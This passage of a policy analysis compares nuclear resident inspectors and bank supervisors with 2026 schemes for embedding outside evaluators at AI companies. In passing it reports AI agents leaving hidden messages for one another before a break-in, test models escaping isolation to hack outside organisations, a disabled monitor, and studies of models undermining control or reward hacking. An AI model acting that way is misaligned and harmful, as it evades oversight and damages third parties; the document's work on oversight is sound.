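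The largest change was a cut in inspection. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed cutting the baseline programme at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Emergency preparedness would lose the largest share of its hours, falling from 144 to 63. Security would fall from 287 to 149, although ANS's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) gives a range of 149 to 170.

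The commissioners approved the plan in March and cut further by making the new engineering inspection less frequent. They also kept a team inspection of how companies fix problems, which the staff had wanted to hold only when needed. Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes* says this inspection will now take place every three years with two inspectors instead of four. These decisions would bring the total reduction to slightly over 40%, although the NRC still quotes 38%.

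The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* defends the cuts by arguing that plants have improved and that some inspections took many hours but found very little. One of its good examples is the inspection of how companies identify and fix problems. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings in this area, of which twelve were white. The large team that visited every two years specifically to examine it found none of those twelve. Resident and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems during their ordinary work.

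The order in which the NRC made the changes is harder to defend. It had planned to develop better performance indicators and then reduce inspections in the areas they covered. It dropped the wholesale revision of the indicators after companies said it already had access to enough plant data, but cut the inspections anyway. The commissioners had also ordered a review of whether the existing engineering inspections worked. They suspended that review before it was due and will review the new inspections instead.

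The NRC has also tightened the criteria for recording a green finding. The problem must now generally have had some actual effect, such as causing a shutdown or disabling a safety system. A problem that might only make equipment less reliable in future counts as minor. The company must still correct it, but the public reports will not list it as a finding. The staff expected this to make grading more consistent, but acknowledged that it could reduce confidence in the NRC's openness and affect the search for safety culture themes. With fewer findings, a plant is less likely to reach 12 or 20. The NRC's Region III office formally disagreed with the proposed screening rules, and the agency has not published its reasons.

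Davis-Besse is an uncomfortable precedent here because the early clues were mostly rust and clogged filters, and no safety system had failed. The same package reduces the hours inspectors spend checking for boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

In August 2026 the NRC changed its criteria for radiation findings too. A "substantial potential for overexposure" is no longer enough to put a finding above green, according to its *Change Notice 26-035* (2026). The notice also ended grading based on ALARA, the duty the NRC wants to drop from its rules.

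Residents' own baseline inspections will take 232 fewer hours a year. Residents will take over some of the visiting specialists' work and be available for extra inspections when a plant has problems. The staff called this availability "essential" because the cuts are likely to reduce the number of regional inspectors. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, the NRC is moving resources from oversight to licensing and expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors.

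The staff aim to finish reviewing the changes by December 2028. The commissioners' March decision allows them to adjust the inspection programme again if safety declines significantly. The promise to keep two residents at each plant applies only to the large water-cooled reactors operating today. The NRC is still deciding how much inspection the new designs need and whether to station residents at those plants.

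## What advocates of embedded staff take from nuclear regulation and from banking

Some people who want close oversight of AI companies start from the NRC's two resident inspectors per plant, an arrangement that is easy to picture, but the detailed proposals mostly borrow from banking. Bank supervisors have many of the same rights as NRC residents, but they rely more on reports and meetings, and many work mainly from their own offices.

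### What "embedding" can include

Suppose a government assigns an official to an AI company. The arrangement could have any of these features:

- Physical presence: the official has a desk in the company's building.
- Employee-like access: the official can open the same files and chat channels as an ordinary employee, without asking each time.
- Dedicated staff: the official works on this company and no other.
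- Continuous information: records reach the official every day or week, not only before a release.
- Discretion: the official decides what to examine next.
- Public reporting: outsiders can read what the official found.
- Power to stop an activity: the official, or the agency behind the official, can halt a training run or take a model out of use.

An official working inside an AI company might see only the documents that the company selects, while one in a distant government office might receive the company's monitoring logs every hour. The distant official would have a much better chance of noticing AI agents leaving messages for one another, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in.

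The US NRC's resident inspectors are based on site but cannot order a shutdown, whereas the UK ONR's visiting inspectors can stop a dangerous activity themselves.

### How American bank supervision works

Several agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees the holding companies that own the largest ones, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees nationally chartered banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, many more than the NRC keeps at a typical nuclear site.

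A large bank sends its supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its business and how it controls risk. The supervisors spend most of their time reviewing these reports. They also regularly meet people at the bank, from directors to specialists, and can ask open questions, such as how a manager became comfortable with a decision. Each year they plan which subjects to examine more deeply.

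Suppose a bank reports that its losses on office buildings have barely changed, although prices have fallen sharply. Even if the report breaks no rule, a supervisor can ask for the loan files, interview the people who valued the buildings and find out whether the directors discussed the figures.

The Federal Reserve's supervisors mainly judge whether a bank has good processes for finding and managing its risks, and the bank remains responsible for those risks. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important, or when they suspect the bank's account is incomplete or misleading. ONR similarly inspects both a company's safety arrangements and how well the company carries them out.

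Being on site matters less for supervising a bank than for supervising a nuclear plant. In the US, the OCC tends to base staff permanently at large banks, but British bank regulators tend not to, because they can do almost all of the work remotely. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can hear a pump making an odd noise, whereas most of the evidence about an AI model is in logs, test results and messages between staff, so in this respect an AI company is more like a bank. Its supervisors might still need to work in the building when they examine a model's inner workings, since the company would not want to send its most valuable files elsewhere.

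Bank supervisors also disclose much less than the NRC, which posts its inspection reports online. American bank examination reports and ratings are confidential by law, partly because news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank. Regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and they usually publish such formal orders. An AI proposal that cites banking as its precedent but includes public reports therefore follows only part of the banking model.

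### The proposals and their precedents

Some advocates of close AI regulation find banking a more useful comparison than the NRC's resident inspectors. They argue that the nuclear example is misleading because an on-site office is just a practical decision about where to put supervisors. In their view, the important features are wide rights to information, discretion in using them, and staff who know one company well. Bank supervision has all three, often without an on-site office.

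Government staff can specialise in one company only if the law regulates the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models, and cited financial services and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. They did not propose embedded staff or any other specific duty, but their argument supports having a team for each company.

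Advocates' main example of regulating individual models rather than companies was SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year, outperformed many of the leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. A law that applied to any company spending more than a certain amount on AI research would avoid this problem, because its coverage would not depend on how much computation was used to train each model.

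Peter Wills draws on bank supervision to argue, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, that supervision might be the best way to manage AI's risks while allowing innovation. A longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), uses "supervision" to mean that government staff have both powers to gather information and significant discretion. Under this approach, supervisors could prohibit, delay or reverse the deployment of a model. The article concedes that supervisors can have real power with limited accountability, and tries to explain why they often use it well.

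Amodei also cited banking in September 2026, but wanted evaluators from private organisations such as METR. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Anthropic offered them desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without its editorial control. They could also publish what access they did not get. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support within hours. By mid-October a METR team had begun receiving this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

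David Karpf objected to the comparison with banking in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argued that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. This is a fair criticism of what Anthropic offered in September. If METR published an alarming report, customers and staff might care a great deal, but METR could not order the company to do anything. However, Amodei had also called on governments to require the same access at other companies. In November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

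Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants to connect private evaluators to the government. A few people from an outside organisation would join an AI developer's chat channels, sit in its cafeteria, look through logs, ask to speak to executives and investigate incidents. They would have little authority of their own, but they would have what Leicht calls a "red button", a direct line to someone in government who could intervene. Leicht thinks government employees should not do this work, because giving the government such deep access to private companies would be too intrusive.

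Leicht would prefer a law, and suggested building on the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, but did not expect Congress to act in time. In the short-term version, the White House would call a company and ask it to let the evaluators in. Leicht thought the companies would probably agree because they would not want to find out what happens if they refuse. This could start quickly, but it would give the evaluators no legal right of access comparable to the NRC's under 10 CFR 50.70, and access could depend on who is in the White House.

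Leicht's case rests mainly on the speed of AI development, not on a precedent from another industry. However, the scheme could be run through a self-regulatory organisation, a model taken from finance. AI companies would agree on standards under government guidance, and outside evaluators would audit the companies against them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on the tradition of independent auditing in high-stakes industries.

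Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has made the proposal closest to placing government staff inside AI companies. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) calls for a dedicated oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Government examiners would inspect each developer's safety practices while other federal teams tested its models. ARI does not specify whether the examiners would be based at the company.

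ARI's examiners would check whether the developer follows its own published safety plan and whether that plan meets minimum federal standards. The second check matters at least as much as the first, because a developer could follow a weak plan perfectly. Private firms might later take over much of the first check, but the government would always keep the second. ARI would also rotate examination teams and restrict movement between the examiners and the companies, which addresses the same worry as the NRC's limit on how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant.

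State law is less ambitious. Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish safety plans, but ARI complains that the laws do not guarantee the plans are any good.

None of these proposals appears to be modeled on the NRC's resident inspectors. People who compare AI with nuclear power may be thinking of other parts of nuclear regulation. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Those are features of how companies design and license a plant, and a regulator could require them without stationing anyone on site.

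The table compares the existing regimes with the three proposals that would create a standing team of outsiders.

| Feature | NRC | ONR | Supervision of the largest US banks | Amodei | Leicht | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Full-time | Visits | Depends on the agency | Desks and badges | Yes | Not specified |
| Employee-like access | Yes, by law | Legal right to enter and ask questions | Wide legal rights to information | Yes | Chat channels, logs and executives | Models and safety practices |
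| Dedicated staff | At least two per site | Inspectors assigned to particular sites | 15 to 20 per firm at the Federal Reserve in 2014 | A team at each company | A few people at each company | A standing oversight team |
| Continuous information | Yes | Partly | Yes, some of it daily | Yes | Yes | Scheduled examinations, quarterly filings and incident reports |
| Discretion over what to examine | Some, within a set programme | Wide | Wide | Not specified | Wide | Some, guided by published standards |
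| Public reporting | Inspection reports | Some reports | Mostly confidential | Evaluators publish their main findings | Mainly reports to government | Yearly summary |
| Power to stop an activity | The agency | The agency and individual inspectors | The agencies | None in September; the government in November | The government, if it chooses to intervene | The government, for 72 hours unless it goes to court |

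In both schemes that use private evaluators, any power to stop the company belongs to the government. NRC resident inspectors cannot order a plant to shut down either, but they work for the agency that can. A private evaluator has to persuade officials in a separate organisation, who may be busy or have other priorities.

### Why presence is easier to borrow than licensing

Advocates can ask for government staff inside AI companies now, without first settling how safe a model must be. The NRC needs detailed standards before it can license a reactor, and Part 53 alone took nearly six years to write. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that in four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the big AI companies' software. Officials who had begun a detailed AI rulebook at the start of that period would probably still have been writing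 it when the models had changed completely.

An embedded team can start sooner. It can read logs, attend meetings and ask why the company switched off a monitor, even if nobody has written a rule about monitors. Its findings could also help the government write better rules later. ARI would use the combined findings of its examinations as one of several sources for updating the federal standards.

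Embedded staff can also observe training and internal use, which tests of finished models can miss. Leicht makes this point about decisions such as how to set up a training run, which the company may make long before the public sees anything. A hold point before training could also help, but someone would first have to decide what the company must show to pass it.

The third attraction is that nobody has to wait for approval. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has attacked the idea of an AI regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, which would handicap the United States against China, which would not impose the same constraints.

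Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of regulated industries thrive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people support licensing drivers. China has some stricter AI rules than the United States, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. Kahn added that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly.

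These are good replies to the claim that regulation destroys competition, but they don't fully answer the complaint about queues. A restaurant that opens three months late loses three months of sales, while an AI company whose model waits three months may find that a competitor has released a better one. ONR tells nuclear companies to allow about three months for a decision at a hold point, but their projects take a decade or more, so the wait does them much less harm than it would do an AI company. Whether a queue would form depends on how many models need approval, how many people are available to test them and whether the law sets a deadline.

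A company does not have to wait for approval from an evaluator who only watches and reports, which probably makes the idea easier for companies to accept. Ough suggests that Amodei's offer could last partly because it might reduce pressure from legislators. But the NRC can make a company wait for permission, which gives the company a strong reason to answer its questions. An evaluator without that power depends much more on the company's goodwill.

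Embedding would still require many experts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. If teams were as large as the Federal Reserve's in 2014, the government would need 75 to 100 people to cover five companies. That is far fewer than ONR's staff of over 600, but people who understand frontier AI are scarce and expensive.

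These officials would also need some independence from politicians. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An embedded official in that position might hesitate to report something the White House did not want to hear.

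### Proposals that would also require approval

Some advocates of embedding also want prior permission. In June 2026 Amodei proposed oversight modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. In November he called for mandatory tests by government agencies or outside organisations they license, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, or even its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

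Amodei treats embedded evaluators and the government's power to decide whether a model may proceed as separate principles. The evaluators would see how the company works from day to day, and the government would make the decision. The NRC divides the work in a similar way, although Amodei's precedents are banking and aviation.

Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. One option is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do this kind of research. A required waiting period would delay the company without putting it in a queue, since it would know from the start when the wait would end.

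Anthropic had been more cautious about the power to block models in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework proposed that independent evaluators see a company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. It offered several options for what the government could do next. Under one, an agency could act only on specific failures, such as a missing report, an evaluator who lacked enough time or access, or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the risk. Under another, the agency would have to sue the company instead of imposing a remedy itself.

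These limits would protect companies from an official with a grudge, but they would take away much of what makes bank supervision useful. A bank supervisor can pursue a concern that doesn't fit any category. Under the narrowest version of Anthropic's plan, an agency that disagreed with a reassuring evaluation could do little about it if the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access.

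OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing by a government agency before the most capable models are released to the public, but the agency could not approve or block them. It would recommend safety measures, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If the agency missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. For models used inside the company, the paper proposes periodic assessments by outside organisations that the agency has certified.

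Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and three companies submit models in the same week to an agency that can test only two at a time. On day 31, the third company could release its model before the agency had finished testing it. The deadline solves the problem that Sacks described, but an underfunded agency would let more models through untested. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that the requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases.

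ARI would rely mainly on its published standards and on stop-work conditions that each developer would have to write into its safety plan. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would halt development or deployment until they settled the dispute. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately stop development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

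Some American AI companies already have to wait for the government before releasing models. ARI complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". An AI company in this position does not know what it has to show, whereas a company applying to build a reactor can read the manual that the NRC's reviewers will use.

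## Embedded evaluators now at work compared with NRC residents

The outsiders who now work inside AI companies come from private organisations, while the federal officials who hold back AI models appear to do so from their own offices. Anthropic gave a team from METR access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. The arrangements are weeks old, but the parties have published enough to compare them with a resident inspector's job.

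### METR at Anthropic

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's staff have employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. Amodei had offered this access on an ongoing basis, with Anthropic having no editorial control over the evaluators' main findings.

In May, METR (2026) had to judge some of Anthropic's safety claims from the company's own February risk report, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey was little help in judging the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

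A later METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, shows what internal data can add. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the findings made people in the field worry about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

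Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. The NRC also keeps some findings from the public, such as the details of security weaknesses at power plants. But there the regulator decides what to withhold, whereas Anthropic made that decision about an assessment of itself.

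### The four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their first projects concern how models behave during training and internal use. Trouble began at these stages before the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's choice of focus is at least sensible.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms for an embedded evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have staff at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits the scoring system instead of doing the task. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' raw written reasoning.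 They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for anything else. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also barred from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research model. If Transluce found alarming behaviour in a similar model, it could put the details in the unredacted report for the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not in the public report.

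In Apollo Research's longer pilot, a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can check.

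METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than its arrangement with Anthropic. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can sample versions of the model saved during training, read records of its attempts at tasks, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. The two organisations have also agreed in principle that METR will test the monitors.

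Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use the results to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for all four organisations and thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work, but a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying is an odd choice for an independent check on OpenAI.

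Evaluators have better publication rights now than they did in the summer. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Under the terms Transluce and Apollo describe, OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential details but does not approve the report as a whole. OpenAI may still be able to delay a report, because its principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

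### Altman's promise and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November terms do not provide this, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and its announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilots satisfy the Accord, but considers Altman's promise much stronger. OpenAI could therefore be meeting its commitments under the Accord without keeping its chief executive's public promise. Mowshowitz also gives the company some credit because nobody was forcing it to let these organisations in.

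Other critics focused on whom the assessors could talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

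Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have had a grievance, but he also knew better than most people what outside evaluators need.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

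An assessor who can examine unreleased models and training records may well see things that many OpenAI employees cannot. But an ordinary employee overhears conversations, reads messages about other teams' problems, and can ask a colleague what went wrong last week. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the early signs reached different people at OpenAI, and someone who could read all their messages might have connected the signs. An assessor restricted to one training run would have been much less likely to do so.

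By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while discussions continued.

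Chen's reply does not rule out wider access later. But OpenAI had announced that the first stage would include selected "models and training checkpoints", in the plural, as well as monitoring systems and relevant researchers. One part of one model's training would be a surprisingly narrow reading of that. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access offered was not enough for Apollo to assess the claims it had set out to test. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

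At a nuclear plant, a disagreement like this would be about what a federal rule means, and a court could settle it. At OpenAI, the two sides were still negotiating after the project had been announced, and only one of them had access to the files.

### An evaluator and a resident, point by point

The table sets Transluce's published terms beside the position of an NRC resident inspector.

| | NRC resident | Transluce at OpenAI |
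|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | The NRC | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve each person |
| Who pays? | The NRC, which recovers costs through fees on companies | Not OpenAI, except for computing, devices and workspace |
| Who controls how long they stay? | The NRC | The two sides agreed on six weeks |
| What may they see? | Most of the plant and its records, immediately and without an escort | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents |
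| Whom do they tell? | Plant managers, the NRC and the public | OpenAI, the board committee and, after redactions, the public |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Correction by the company, and possibly extra inspections, a fine or a shutdown | Publicity, and whatever OpenAI decides to do |

**Selection.** OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible because a careless evaluator could leak valuable secrets, and NRC residents also have to comply with a plant's security controls. OpenAI's earlier choice of which organisations to invite matters more. If it dislikes the results, it can invite different organisations next year, whereas a power company cannot switch to another regulator.

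The nuclear industry largely funds NRC residents' salaries through the fees it pays the NRC. In that narrow sense, Transluce depends less on OpenAI than the NRC does on power companies. But the fees are compulsory, so a plant owner cannot reduce them by complaining about a strict inspector, whereas Transluce needs OpenAI's cooperation to continue its work. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not finalised the details. Transluce therefore has to write a frank report about OpenAI while negotiating with it over the next project.

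Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and then evaluates the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

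The example is extreme, and some of these risks exist in nuclear regulation too, where many residents used to work for the industry. Better rules could deal with most of them, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back, and no disclosure form would show this. METR admitted to a similar worry after its Hugging Face investigation.

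The NRC decides when a resident leaves a plant, and the company must give the resident access until then. Transluce's published terms do not cover what happens if OpenAI wants an approved evaluator to leave early. OpenAI may not need to remove anyone, because it can refuse requests for more access and let the six weeks run out. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly, but all of these people belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.

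**Conversations with staff.** Workers at a nuclear plant can bring safety concerns to a resident in confidence, and the NRC can fine a company that punishes them for it. By contrast, if an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo over lunch that somebody turned off a monitor during part of a training run, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

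This rule helps in some ways because lunchtime gossip is often wrong and a formal statement is better evidence. But an engineer who talks has to trust that the company will not identify them. Engineers outside the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation until Apollo has involved OpenAI, so those with the most awkward news may keep it to themselves. The recent firings may make them more cautious, even if the firings had nothing to do with the evaluators.

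**Reporting.** Residents report to an NRC branch chief, and the public reports appear every quarter. Transluce and Apollo have more freedom than residents because they report to the public themselves. They can also describe what OpenAI did not let them see. This is valuable because a reader who learns that Apollo saw only one training run will not mistake its report for an assessment of the whole company, though it is less useful to someone who wants to know about the other runs.

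The NRC's manual sets out the steps that normally follow a white finding or worse, even if nobody outside the industry notices the finding. A bad finding about an AI model triggers no such automatic response. In September, Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if companies gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

Companies do sometimes respond. Five days after METR's November assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on expectations about future models, not observations of current ones, so METR's findings may not have been the reason. Publicity can also influence customers, investors and legislators. But an evaluator can't tell in advance whether any of them will react, and a company can often wait for the attention to pass.

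### What the US government does itself

An evaluator with a serious finding for the American government would most obviously take it to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But CAISI is poorly equipped to act as a regulator. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, calls it a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

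In April, the centre had seemed likely to get a leader. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* noted reports that Chris Fall would become director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that around the same time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men.

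The Associated Press story also covered the request for staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News, which carried the story, describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Informal reporting makes it hard for outsiders to know who decides what the centre tests or what it does with the results. The White House could have good reasons to want closer coordination, since AI now affects national security and involves several agencies. But companies might also hope for gentler assessments if they have friends in the White House, or fear harsher ones if they have fallen out with the president.

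The NRC is not fully insulated from politics either, now that the White House reviews its planned rules. But it publishes its inspection reports and its procedure for grading inspectors' findings. If an official told the NRC to ignore a broken generator, there would at least be a rule and a public record showing what it should have done. CAISI's work currently leaves much less of a public record.

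A June 2026 executive order also called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

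Anthropic employees and industry experts complained that the withdrawal was targeted and unreasonable (Caffier, 2026, *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted*). Whether or not they were right, the government showed that it can stop a company from offering a model even when it has no inspector at the company. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

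Evaluators inside AI companies in the United States therefore cannot stop anything themselves, and the terms Transluce has published give them no formal route to the officials who can. A resident inspector who finds a serious problem reports it to a superior at the NRC, which can shut the plant, whereas an evaluator at OpenAI reports it to the company.

According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that companies can keep AI safe by hosting outside organisations. The state of CAISSI gives the first claim some support. The second is less convincing while OpenAI and Apollo cannot agree on what Apollo may see. OpenAI's policy paper is also more favourable to government involvement than Faisal's account suggests, since it proposes compulsory government testing of the most capable models before release.

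British and American government testers have so far worked less closely with developers than private evaluators have. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both countries' AI safety institutes and with private organisations, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. A government can do such testing without sending anyone to the company. Neither country appears to have an official stationed at a frontier developer, so nobody currently combines the access of METR's team at Anthropic with the legal authority behind an NRC resident.

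## The argument for embedding staff, premise by premise

An official with METR's access to Anthropic and the legal backing of an NRC resident would be a new kind of inspector. The case for creating that job depends on six claims:

1. An AI model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company.
2. Company reports and scheduled tests miss some of this danger, or someone can game them.
3. A person who is there continuously would notice it in time.
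4. There are few enough frontier developers for a government to afford this.
5. Evaluators can work closely with a company and stay independent of it.
6. The evaluator should be a government official.

Good evidence from 2026 supports the first two premises. The next three draw heavily on nuclear power and banking, and the sixth is the most doubtful. Someone can accept the first five and reject the sixth, as Leicht does, or accept only the first two and conclude that outsiders mainly need better data.

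### 1. A model can do harm before release

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-known example, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists similar incidents at two of OpenAI's competitors. During cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, models that were supposed to be offline reached the internet because the test machines were misconfigured, and broke into the live systems of at least three organisations. A Meta model did much the same to another company.

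All of these models were taking hacking tests, so a sceptic could reply that the companies had asked for attacks and only needed to isolate the tests better. On this view, the incidents are poor evidence of how a model behaves when it is helping an engineer write code.

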